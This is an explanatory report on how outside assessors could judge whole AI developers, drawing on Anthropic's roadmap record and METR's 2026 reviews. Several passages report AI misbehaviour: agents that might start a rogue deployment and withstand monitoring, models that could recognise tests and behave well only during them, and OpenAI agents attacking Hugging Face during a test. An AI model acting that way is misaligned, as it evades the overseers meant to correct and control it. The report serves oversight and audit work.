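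Anthropic's evidence on research automation is also getting weaker. By February its models were scoring at or near the maximum on most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In August it judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress, a threshold at which it thinks self-improving AI may become a concern. But it was less confident in that judgment than before, SiliconANGLE reports. Axios reports that its confidence fell because its most concrete task-based tests could no longer register improvements.

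Outside review can lead to corrections. In May, METR (2026) published two reviews of the February section on automated research. One assessed the text as Anthropic had first supplied it, and the other accounted for changes METR expected in the public version. METR recommended that readers consult the original, but publishing both also let them see how its opinion had changed.

### Aims, commitments, promises and forecasts

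Companies use the word "plan" for statements that bind them to very different degrees. OpenAI, for example, has said that it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Assessors can learn from this stated aim what the company wants, and they can later check whether it met the date. But OpenAI would suffer little beyond some embarrassment if it missed the date.

Contracts for chips or electricity, such as those in Anthropic's prospectus, are binding, so they are strong evidence of future capacity, though weak evidence of what the developer will use it for.

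Anthropic's 2026 policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets dated goals for security, safeguards and policy work, but Anthropic (2026) warns that its roadmaps are "subject to change". The company says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot carry it out. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that these are public goals and not commitments. That is fair, but outsiders can still see whether the company met a dated goal. The public version has redactions, but all full-time employees receive the complete text, so several thousand people could notice if the company quietly ignored the roadmap.

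A company also makes forecasts, most of which stay in budgets and board papers. These can be more informative than its public aims, because managers rely on them when deciding how many people to hire and chips to order. Anthropic published one such forecast in the roadmap, which says it is plausible that, as soon as early 2027, the company's systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

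Comparing the forecast with the promises reveals two problems. Anthropic's main goal for protecting its models against theft and tampering is due on 1 July 2027, several months after the earliest date in the forecast. The company also expects to be carrying out consistent alignment audits by the time the forecast comes true, but on the same page it retires the dated goal that covered them. The passage may be out of date, since part of the section is dated February. Assessors should ask the company which text its managers are using.

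### How the European Central Bank judges a bank's plan

Bank supervisors have a similar problem, because a bank's business plan is partly a forecast and partly a sales pitch. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area and reviews them each year in its Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process. A team of ECB and national staff examines each bank's business model, its governance and risk management, the risks to its capital, and the risks to its liquidity, meaning its ability to pay its debts on time.

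To assess the business model, the team first works out how the bank makes money and which activities it depends on. It then reads the bank's strategic plan and financial forecasts, and judges whether the assumptions are plausible and the managers can carry out the plan. The ECB calls a business model viable if it can produce acceptable returns over the next year, and sustainable if it can do so over at least three years. A bank with good profits today can therefore receive a poor score if its plan relies on growth in a shrinking market.

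In the ECB's established method, a set of indicators produces a standard score from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk), which supervisors then adjust using their judgement. They can improve the score by one step or worsen it by two. These limits help different teams treat similar banks alike, and they make it easier to be strict than lenient.

The team then combines the four scores into one without simply averaging them. Suppose a bank scores 2 for governance, capital and liquidity, but 4 for its business model. The average is 2.5, but if the bank keeps losing money, the losses will eventually use up the capital that looks adequate now, so supervisors could reasonably give it a 3. The ECB also compares the bank with its peers and hears its objections. It can then require the bank to hold more capital or change how it manages its risks.

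### Why an AI company is different

A bank supervisor mainly worries that a bank's plan might fail, but an AI developer's plan may be most dangerous if it succeeds. If Larkfield had enough chips, money and skilled staff to automate its research, a bank supervisor would count all of that in its favour. Assessors of an AI company need to score the plan's chance of success and the company's ability to control the result separately. They should not average the two scores, because excellent prospects of success would then make up for poor control.

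The ECB can also demand a bank's plan, inspect its offices and impose requirements, while assessors of Larkfield can see only what the company or the law allows. Bank supervisors have learned from many failures which indicators tend to come before trouble. Nobody has a comparable record for AI developers, so a standard score based on indicators would seem more precise than it was.

The ECB's yearly cycle would also be too slow. Anthropic recorded twelve updates to its roadmap between April and October 2026, and it finished training three internal models in roughly the second half of that period. Assessors would need to review the plan again whenever a large training run ended or the company changed a safety goal.

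### Checking whether the resources match

The part of the ECB's method that carries over best is the comparison between a plan and the means to carry it out. Suppose Larkfield's programme to automate its research would run 50,000 AI agents at once, each using a model with 200 billion active parameters and writing 50 tokens a second. At two operations per parameter for each token, and ignoring the text the agents read, they would need

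$$50{,}000 \times 50 \times 2 \times (2\times10^{11}) = 10^{18}\ \text{FLOP per second}.$$

Chips usually run well below their peak speed when a model generates text. If each chip achieves 10 per cent of its peak of $10^{15}$ operations a second, the programme would need about 10,000 chips, so Larkfield's 25,000 unexplained chips would be more than enough. If the calculation had given 500,000 chips and Larkfield had ordered none, the assessors could have treated the announcement mainly as publicity.

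Assessors can do a similar check using staff and budgets. If a company says safety is central to its programme but has assigned three people to monitor 50,000 agents, it has probably not planned the monitoring seriously.

### Scoring earlier promises

A company's record helps assessors decide how much weight to give its next promise. Anthropic keeps a public archive of its former roadmap goals, which makes its record unusually easy to check.

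| Goal | First target date | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; it later decided against a dated follow-up goal |
| Choose long-term security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April |
| Plan a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Date moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
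| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Done by 8 July |
| Check that training follows Claude's published principles | 1 October 2026 | Mostly done; goal retired on 19 October |
| Automate the search for weaknesses in safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

The last goal in the table was the easiest to judge, because Anthropic had said in advance what would count as success. Its automated system had to find weaknesses at least as serious as those found by outsiders competing for rewards. In 24 comparisons, it beat the best human submission 23 times and matched it once. The goal on Claude's principles was vaguer. Anthropic stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data because the check had found nothing that its other reviews had missed. It also tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended.

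On a scale like the ECB's, a promise kept in full and on time might get a 1, one kept with modest delays or omissions a 2, one substantially weakened a 3, and one abandoned a 4. The secure research environment would get a 2. Anthropic changed the date ten days before the original deadline, explaining that it wanted to put the resources into broader security improvements. By the new date it had built working prototypes, which was more than the inventory and cost analysis it had promised for the first phase. But it had done little on the physical security the wider project was meant to cover.

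Anthropic's pledge to pause receives a 4. In its first policy, published in September 2023, the company promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) still listed Anthropic as one of eight developers, out of twelve, with conditions for halting development. The version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

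There is no public evidence that the condition for a pause had been met, so Anthropic seems to have withdrawn the promise without breaking it. It also had a serious argument for doing so, since a company that pauses alone may only let less careful rivals overtake it. thezvi accepts that companies must sometimes be able to relax a rule, because otherwise they would never adopt strict ones, but wants a much higher bar for relaxing them. All twelve policies that METR compared allowed for later updates. Assessors should read any promise together with the clause that lets the company change it.

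A withdrawn promise does not reveal how the company will behave. Six months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic announced that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks while it built better monitoring. Its written policy did not seem to require the pause.

From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon were not running on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's February risk report, published during that period, listed such filters among the company's protections. Anthropic itself disclosed the gap in August. An assessor who scored only the company's dated promises would have missed it, so the record should also cover whether existing safeguards were operating.

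### What would change the plan, and who could stop it

A plan should specify what would make the company slow down or stop. A useful trigger consists of a measurement, a threshold and an action. For example, Larkfield could plant 100 simulated attempts at sabotage each month and suspend its programme if its monitors missed more than five. If it promised only to stop "if the agents become unsafe", its managers could always argue that this had not happened. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview includes a section on observations that could change its risk assessment, which gives assessors a starting point. They would still need to check that Anthropic can make those observations, given that its tests of research ability no longer register improvements.

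Assessors also need to know who can overrule the people running the programme. A roadmap goal that Anthropic retired in October allowed one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to approve temporary internal use of a new model before its alignment audit was complete, provided the audit followed within a reasonable time. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. thezvi notes that the trust could have asked for an outside review of the August risk report but had not.

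Such powers may influence managers even if nobody uses them, but assessors can be more confident in a power that someone has used. At Larkfield, they could ask for board minutes and launch decisions from the past two years and look for a project that the chief executive wanted but someone else delayed. If they find none, they should assume that the chief executive could also keep the research programme running after a trigger is met.

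## Combining the evidence into one judgement

After tracing a developer's compute, models and plans, assessors have an account of the compute in FLOP, a list of the models with their test results, and a collection of contracts, forecasts and promises. This evidence has no common unit, and how assessors combine it can change their answer, so they should decide on their question and method before weighing it.

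### Settling the question

A judgement on a whole developer needs perhaps a dozen questions that are specific enough to answer, covering safeguards and plans as well as chips. "Is Ostmere dangerous?" is too vague, but "Did Ostmere carry out an undeclared training run of about $10^{26}$ FLOP between April and June?" has an answer, even if nobody outside the company knows it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to register their questions, measures and criteria before seeing results, as scientists often do, but also to be free to widen the scope if something unexpected turns up. Auditors can do both if they report which questions they added later.

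The assessors then have to decide what counts as part of the company. Suppose Ostmere owns most of a subsidiary that trains medical models, and a cloud company sells Ostmere's main model to its own customers. It is sensible to draw the boundary around what Ostmere controls, so the subsidiary's chips belong in the compute account if Ostmere can decide what runs on them. The cloud company's chips don't belong there, but the Ostmere model running on them still matters to any question about misuse. Ostmere could move a sensitive project outside that boundary just before the assessment, so the assessors should ask what it transferred to partners during the period being assessed.

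A combined judgement also needs a cut-off date. METR's pilot assessment of four developers covered the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026, so its findings don't extend to a model finished in April.

How sure the assessors need to be depends on what someone will do with the answer. Suppose that an inspection would find any hidden run, that a needless inspection costs one unit of money and trouble, and that missing a run costs nine. Inspecting is worthwhile if the probability $p$ of a hidden run satisfies

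$$9p > 1-p, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 0.10.$$

A false public accusation would do much more damage than a needless inspection, so an accusation needs a far higher probability.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit deserves. The level describes the work behind a finding, not the company's safety, so auditors could have high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

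| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | When feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of a system, written statements, some interviews | Undisclosed systems or training runs, and any deliberate concealment | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, compute allocation records, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples, undisclosed runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
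| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, detailed compute accounts, authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

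An audit is estimated, very roughly, to cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. Audits at the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for every developer within about a year of the state of the art. This level matches the best current practice, so auditors can do it now, and it gives outsiders more than the company's own account. The paper sets AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. It leaves open who should face the higher levels, because AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible when it was written.

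AAL-1 is a reasonable minimum for testing a product but a poor basis for judging a company, because the auditors examine one system and largely take the developer's word for the rest. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not call this an audit. Even AAL-2 would not reliably reveal a hidden run at Ostmere. The assessors would need the compute accounting of AAL-3 for that, although they might manage with less access for other questions. They should give a level for each answer, because a single level for the whole report would overstate some findings and understate others.

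### Four ways to combine the evidence

The simplest method is a weighted score. Suppose assessors rate compute, models and plans from 1 (little concern) to 4 (serious concern), with weights of 20, 40 and 40 per cent. Ostmere gets a 2 for each, so its total is 2.0. Larkfield gets a 4 for its unexplained chips, a 1 for its modest models and a 2 for its plans, which also comes to 2.0. A reader who saw only the totals would not know that Larkfield's compute was a serious concern. With weights of 40, 30 and 30 per cent, Larkfield's total would rise to 2.5 and Ostmere's would stay the same. The ranking therefore depends on the weights, and nobody has good evidence for choosing them.

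Under a weakest-link rule, the overall rating equals the worst individual one, so Larkfield gets a 4. The rule suits safeguards that an attacker can bypass. If thieves can copy a model from the company's storage, the filters on its public product won't stop them from misusing it. But readers can't tell from the rating whether a company has one serious fault or ten. A single mistaken rating can also determine the overall one. If assessors rate 20 items and have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly giving each the worst rating, the chance of at least one such error is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64 per cent. The result can also be too favourable, because parts that are each safe may be dangerous together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still help cause harm when software links many of its actions.

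Engineers in safety-critical industries often write a safety case, a structured argument in which they state a conclusion, list the claims it depends on, and give evidence for each claim. Brundage and colleagues call for research on a version that covers a whole company. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how outsiders can test such an argument. METR rated the main claims separately for the clarity of the evidence, the rigour of the reasoning and its own agreement. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this. METR relied instead on its own tests, and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had substantially automated a risky field of science.

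METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning that no score would have exposed. Anthropic had argued that its model could not fully automate research, but METR replied that AI could greatly speed up progress without full automation, for example by running all the experiments while humans chose the direction.

People who write a structured argument begin with the conclusion and may never think of the claim that would defeat it. Verbal ratings can also conceal how the claims depend on each other. Anthropic concluded in its August risk report that severe, pervasive misalignment was "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed in its models, based on four sub-claims rated only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several reasons can justify more confidence than any one of them, but only if they would not all fail together. For example, if a model could recognise tests and behave well during them, both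 the latest assessment and the company's experience with earlier models might be misleading.

The last method is to update a probability as evidence arrives. Assessors must then state how strong each piece of evidence is, but the precise result can make their guesses look like measurements.

A structured argument is the best way to combine evidence about a whole developer, because readers can see which claims are weak. Within that argument, assessors can rate a set of safeguards that must all hold by its weakest member, and use probabilities for factual questions, such as whether a run took place. A weighted score is useful mainly for deciding which company to examine next.

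### A possible hidden run at Ostmere

Suppose that Ostmere's compute residual, its estimated compute minus its declared uses, rises to $8.4\times10^{25}$ FLOP in the following quarter. The standard deviation is still $5.6\times10^{25}$, so the residual falls just short of the alarm level of $9.2\times10^{25}$. Assessors who looked only for alarms would ignore it, but it is still evidence. To measure its strength, they compare how probable such a residual would be with a hidden run of $10^{26}$ FLOP and with no hidden run. If the errors follow a bell curve, the ratio is

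$$\frac{\exp\left[-\frac{(8.4-10)^2}{2\times5.6^2}\right]}{\exp\left[-\frac{8.4^2}{2\times5.6^2}\right]} \approx 3.$$

The residual is therefore 3 to 1 evidence for a hidden run. The previous quarter's residual of $3\times10^{25}$ was, by the same formula, about 2 to 1 evidence against one.

The site also appears to use more electricity than the declared jobs need, which the assessors judge twice as likely if there was a hidden run. The engineers they interview all deny that there was one. The assessors would expect that denial if there was no hidden run, but they think there is a 50 per cent chance they would hear it even if there was one, because the engineers might not know or might lie. The interviews therefore count 2 to 1 against a hidden run.

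Before seeing any of this, the assessors put the probability of a hidden run at 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. If the three items are independent, they multiply the odds by each ratio in turn:

$$\frac{1}{19}\times 3\times 2\times \frac{1}{2}=\frac{3}{19}, \qquad \frac{3}{3+19}\approx 0.14.$$

At 14 per cent, the probability is above the 10 per cent level at which an inspection is worthwhile.

Then someone asks where the electricity figure came from. It turns out that nobody read a meter. An analyst took the team's estimate of Ostmere's chips and assumed one kilowatt for each. The residual rests on the same estimate, so if the team has counted too many chips, both figures are too high. The electricity figure adds nothing, and its ratio becomes 1:

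$$\frac{1}{19}\times 3\times 1\times \frac{1}{2}=\frac{1.5}{19}, \qquad \frac{1.5}{1.5+19}\approx 0.07.$$

The case for an inspection has gone, although nothing at Ostmere has changed.

The starting probability matters just as much. If all three items are independent, assessors who start at 1 per cent would end at about 3 per cent, and those who start at 20 per cent would end at about 43 per cent. Nobody has a record of past hidden runs that would help them choose between these starting points, so assessors should publish results for a range of them and let readers apply their own.

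### Why shared origins matter more than numbers

Suppose five newspapers report that Ostmere is training a secret model, and each report alone is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. If the reporters had five independent sources, the reports together would be 32 times as likely if the claim is true, which would raise a probability of 5 per cent to about 63 per cent. If they all relied on the same former employee, the reports together would be only twice as likely, and the probability would rise to just under 10 per cent. Ten more reports from the same source would not change this.

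The overlap is harder to notice when a company's own statements help assessors interpret test results. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5, and OpenAI's answers to it made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. Using what OpenAI knew was sensible, but it meant that the test results and the answers were no longer fully independent. If OpenAI had been mistaken about its own training, METR might also have misread the tests.

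Assessors can look for shared origins by tracing each item back to whoever first measured or observed it, then treating items with the same origin as one. The overlap is often only partial. If Ostmere's electricity figure came from its own meters, it would be a separate measurement from the job records, but Ostmere might have altered both. Readings from the electricity supplier could restore the full 2 to 1, or show that there was no excess to explain.

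Shared origins can weaken reassuring evidence too. If Ostmere chose the engineers and told them what to say, their denials only repeat its declaration. If we count neither the interviews nor the electricity figure, only the residual's 3 to 1 remains, and the probability is again 14 per cent.

### Contradictions, gaps and disagreement

Two good sources will often disagree. METR found that test scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. But staff using the company's best internal model thought it made them around 12 times as productive. Both could be right, because people may finish their own tasks quickly and then wait for chips or for someone else's decision. METR's earlier experiments with programmers also give some reason to suspect that the staff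 are overestimating. An average of the two figures would be meaningless, so assessors should report both, list the possible explanations and say which measurement would decide between them.

The assessment should also state why any evidence is missing. The company may never have kept the record, the assessors may not have asked for it, or the company may have refused. A missing answer can easily be treated as a no, as in Anthropic's survey of 16 staff on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five people did not at first choose the lowest option. Anthropic followed up with them, and although one never gave a direct answer, it reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR also noted that the lowest option covered any probability below 50 per cent, so even if everyone had chosen it, the survey could not have shown that the risk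 was very low.

Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, with a fair process for settling disputes. The strength of that inference depends on how often honest companies refuse. Suppose that 60 per cent of developers with a hidden run would withhold their job records, and that 30 per cent of honest ones would do so to protect trade secrets. A refusal would then double the odds of a hidden run, raising a 5 per cent probability to about 10 per cent. If the company also turned down an offer to show the records only on its own premises, trade secrets would be a less convincing explanation.

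Members of the team will disagree too, and each should write down an estimate before they discuss them. Suppose three assessors put the chance of a hidden run at 3, 7 and 32 per cent. The average is 14 per cent, which none of them believes. The third may have heard something in an interview that the others missed, or may have counted the same evidence twice. If they still disagree after talking it through, the report should give the range and explain why they disagree.

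A public disagreement can be hard to interpret when the two sides may be judging models from different dates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it "plausible" that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' work and thought the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. She may have been more certain than the reviewers, or thinking of models that Anthropic finished after July.

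### Matching the words to the access

A lack of evidence against Ostmere would support a different conclusion at each assurance level. At AAL-1, the assessors could write that they saw no sign of an undeclared run in the documents Ostmere gave them. At AAL-2, they could add that the compute records they sampled matched its declarations. They would need AAL-3 to write that Ostmere had carried out no undeclared run above a stated size. A phrase such as "we found no evidence" would be true at all three levels, so the assessors should also say where they looked.

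In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state the limits of their review before its findings. They call it "relatively lightweight", say that they used only Anthropic's internal risk report, and disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Readers can then see that the review checked Anthropic's reasoning but did not investigate the company.

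An assessor with greater access may see far more than it can publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

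An assessment therefore has two levels of confidence, one for the assessors who saw the evidence and one for readers who have to trust them. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another team with the same access might reach a different conclusion, so a second opinion would help the public more than a longer summary from the first team.

Assessors should also state when their conclusions would stop applying. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding and downgrade it automatically when one no longer holds. Ostmere's assessors might withdraw their finding on safeguards if the company gave its main model a new tool or loosened a filter. New information can also make a rating outdated, even if the company has changed nothing. After Anthropic discovered the gap in its biological-weapons filters, it revised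 its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons to a less favourable one, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### One overall assessment or several narrow ones

An overall judgement takes a lot of work, and one alternative is to commission several narrow assessments. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) argues for outside assessments of this kind. The Forum represents AI developers, which have an interest in keeping assessments limited, but its argument is reasonable. Outsiders can repeat a company's tests, try to break its safeguards or supply expertise it lacks, and the company can match the depth of the work to the risk. A model far below any dangerous threshold may need only a targeted check. Narrow assessments also expose fewer secrets, and their questions are easier to answer.

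Brundage and colleagues reply that narrow audits invite abstraction errors, and that missing a riskier model is only one kind. Auditors might confirm that a model is safe with its filters on, and the company might then change the filters for some customers a month later. Auditors might also find the public product secure while the systems that store the models are exposed. More audits do not solve this if each auditor assumes that someone else is checking the connections between the audited parts.

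Critics of the wider view doubt that a few people can do the work. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag after Anthropic let in six METR staff. He expects such a team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents and to leave important things unread. Krell's firm sells security services, but the limit he describes is real. Random sampling can help a small team find widespread faults. If 5 per cent of Ostmere's safety records contain a serious error, a team that checks 60 at random has a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one. Sampling is much less likely to find a single hidden project, so a small team should search for rare problems where they would do the most harm and say which areas it did not reach.

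The necessary skills are also scarce. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic expects evaluators of its most advanced models to be able to tell when a test has failed, for example because the model was only pretending to be well behaved. It also wants them to be independent, to have enough access and to be free to publish. The publications listed in METR's *Updates* between March and early November 2026 include eight reviews or tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, reports and monitoring. A problem that METR's methods miss may go unnoticed in all eight.

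Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole assessment. This brings in more skills, but the lead auditor still has to understand the specialists' work well enough to notice when two of them have relied on the same assumption.

The science of evaluation is also weak. The Forum notes that there are no technical standards for testing the most dangerous abilities, so assessors design their tests differently and their results are hard to compare. Combining poor tests does not fix this, but an assessment of a whole company can also draw on chip records, incident reports and release decisions, which do not depend on those tests. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of models, of the systems around them and of governance. It finds that conclusions about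 models go out of date fastest, while governance audits are cheaper and their results last longer. Combining them costs the most but is the most resilient approach, because one part may reveal a failure in another. The paper is about a company's own auditors, who would have fewer problems with access than outside assessors. Governance records are also a less direct guide to danger, since a well-governed company can still misjudge its model.

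The most serious objection to judging a whole company is that the verdict could give false reassurance. People may remember that the company "passed" and forget the conditions, and a verdict on the whole company would carry more weight than one on a single test. Narrow audits carry the same risk if a company advertises a favourable one as proof that it is safe. Assessors can lower the risk by not condensing their findings into one grade. In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but in the same sentence it questioned whether the models were still below the early warning threshold, a doubt that a single rating of "low" would have left out.

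It is better to divide the work into narrow assessments but make one team responsible for judging the company as a whole. For Ostmere, that team could begin its report with a table listing each question, who answered it, when, and at what assurance level. If nobody had examined the medical subsidiary, the rest of its row would be blank, and the team would have to explain how its overall conclusion allowed for that.

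## What the first whole-company assessments did and found

METR published two assessments in 2026 that went beyond single models, one of four companies together and one of Anthropic alone. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce risks from advanced AI, graded nine companies from the outside.

### METR's report on four companies

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess companies as well as models. METR would regularly judge each company's risk of losing control of its AI, then combine the results into one judgement on the industry. For its pilot, the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR asked more narrowly whether the AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a "rogue deployment" between 16 February and 16 March. A rogue deployment is a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or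 permission. METR also asked how well such a group could have withstood the company's security and monitoring.

The companies let METR test their best internal models and gave it unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR also used its own tests of public models, the companies' system cards, other published research, and a separate exercise in which one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing how well the company monitored its agents. METR concluded from that exercise that it would be very hard for current models to disable or fool the monitors, according to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). The companies' compute was not a main subject, and the closest thing to evidence about their plans was the information on how fast the models were improving.

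METR sorted six key facts under means, motive and opportunity. Means covered the harmful actions agents could take, motive covered whether they might attempt them, and opportunity covered whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. A rogue deployment needs all three, so a company with poor monitoring could still be safe if its agents lacked the means. METR concluded that the agents "plausibly" had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected them to become substantially better at this within months.

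"Plausibly" could mean one chance in ten or one in two, and the difference affects how worried a reader should be. Four months after the period ended, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which supports METR's view that agents might act without permission. However, the attack happened during a test and does not show whether the agents could have kept going once OpenAI tried to stop them.

Outsiders can check little of the evidence about particular companies. METR wrote a report on each of the four companies. These reports were the closest documents to whole-developer assessments, but they remained private, and each company approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Companies had no right to approve the public report itself, an improvement on some earlier arrangements, but they could remove or anonymise facts about themselves. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between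 them. As a result, readers cannot tell which company had the weakest safeguards.

METR also let companies leave the pilot silently at any point before they approved the release of their information. A company that disliked its private report could have left without readers knowing it had taken part. METR disclosed this and added that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, but it stood by its conclusions. Readers can rely more on the main finding than on the absence of information about any one company.

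METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. As of late November, its list of updates did not include the repeat, but it did not include the first report either.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's second assessment covered only Anthropic, and in much more depth. METR asked whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything would soon slow it down. If AI substantially speeds up AI research, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning.

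The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This work was separate from the embedded access that Anthropic gave six METR employees in October.

thezvi reproduces METR's list of what it saw. The evidence on compute included figures for training in many areas and data on how efficiently Anthropic used its chips. For models, METR saw the test scores of unreleased systems, sample tasks and the company's estimates of how quickly its training methods were improving. The evidence on plans included forecasts of how a future model would perform. METR also saw headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code written and spending on AI agents, and held about 15 interviews.

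Even with this access, METR's information had gaps. METR and Anthropic agreed the scope of the interviews in advance and excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR, collecting and analysing data and commenting on the results. METR believed that nobody at Anthropic knew more about measuring the acceleration, so using their help made sense, but it also meant that METR was checking the company's account largely against the company's own raw records. These are harder to slant than written answers but do not replace an independent measurement.

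### Measuring the acceleration

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that puts many test results on a single scale. METR compared two growth rates:

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{index points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{index points gained per year before October 2025}}.$$

Anthropic had made an estimated 1.9 years of progress at the old rate in a single year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

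The interval allows for chance variation in the scores under METR's chosen method, but Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices of method gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that the difference may arise because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

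METR's overall judgement was therefore less precise than the calculation. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Most METR staff on the project shared this view, though they still disagreed considerably among themselves.

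The estimate had risen quickly. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and its later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released.

An invented example shows how a few models can make this much difference. Suppose the index rose 10 points a year before October 2025, and Anthropic's released models gained 13 points over the next nine months. That is about 17 points a year, or 1.7 times the old rate. If an internal model finished at the end of the twelfth month is 19 points above the starting level, the rate over the whole year is 19 points, or 1.9 times the old rate. A real estimate uses every model, not just the latest, but one or two strong models at the end of a short series can still change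 the slope considerably.

Outsiders could not have made this correction. thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then continued at its old pace. The internal models make that explanation much less likely.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already reported in April that public data gave strong evidence of acceleration across the industry on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. But an industry-wide trend does not show whether one company's research has sped up.

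The index could overstate or understate progress. METR warned that it concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and models may be improving more slowly at vaguer work. Anthropic's earlier growth may also have been unusually slow, which would make normal growth look like acceleration. But the index has sometimes understated how much a model's practical effects have grown, and some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended.

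### Ruling out training compute

After Mythos Preview's high scores, Todd listed several possible explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* One was that Anthropic had got a better model simply by spending more on training. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, so it might have been about five times as large. In that case, Anthropic might have brought forward improvements that it could not keep repeating. Todd also thought the company might have been catching up after a weak period. He could not test either explanation directly from outside the company.

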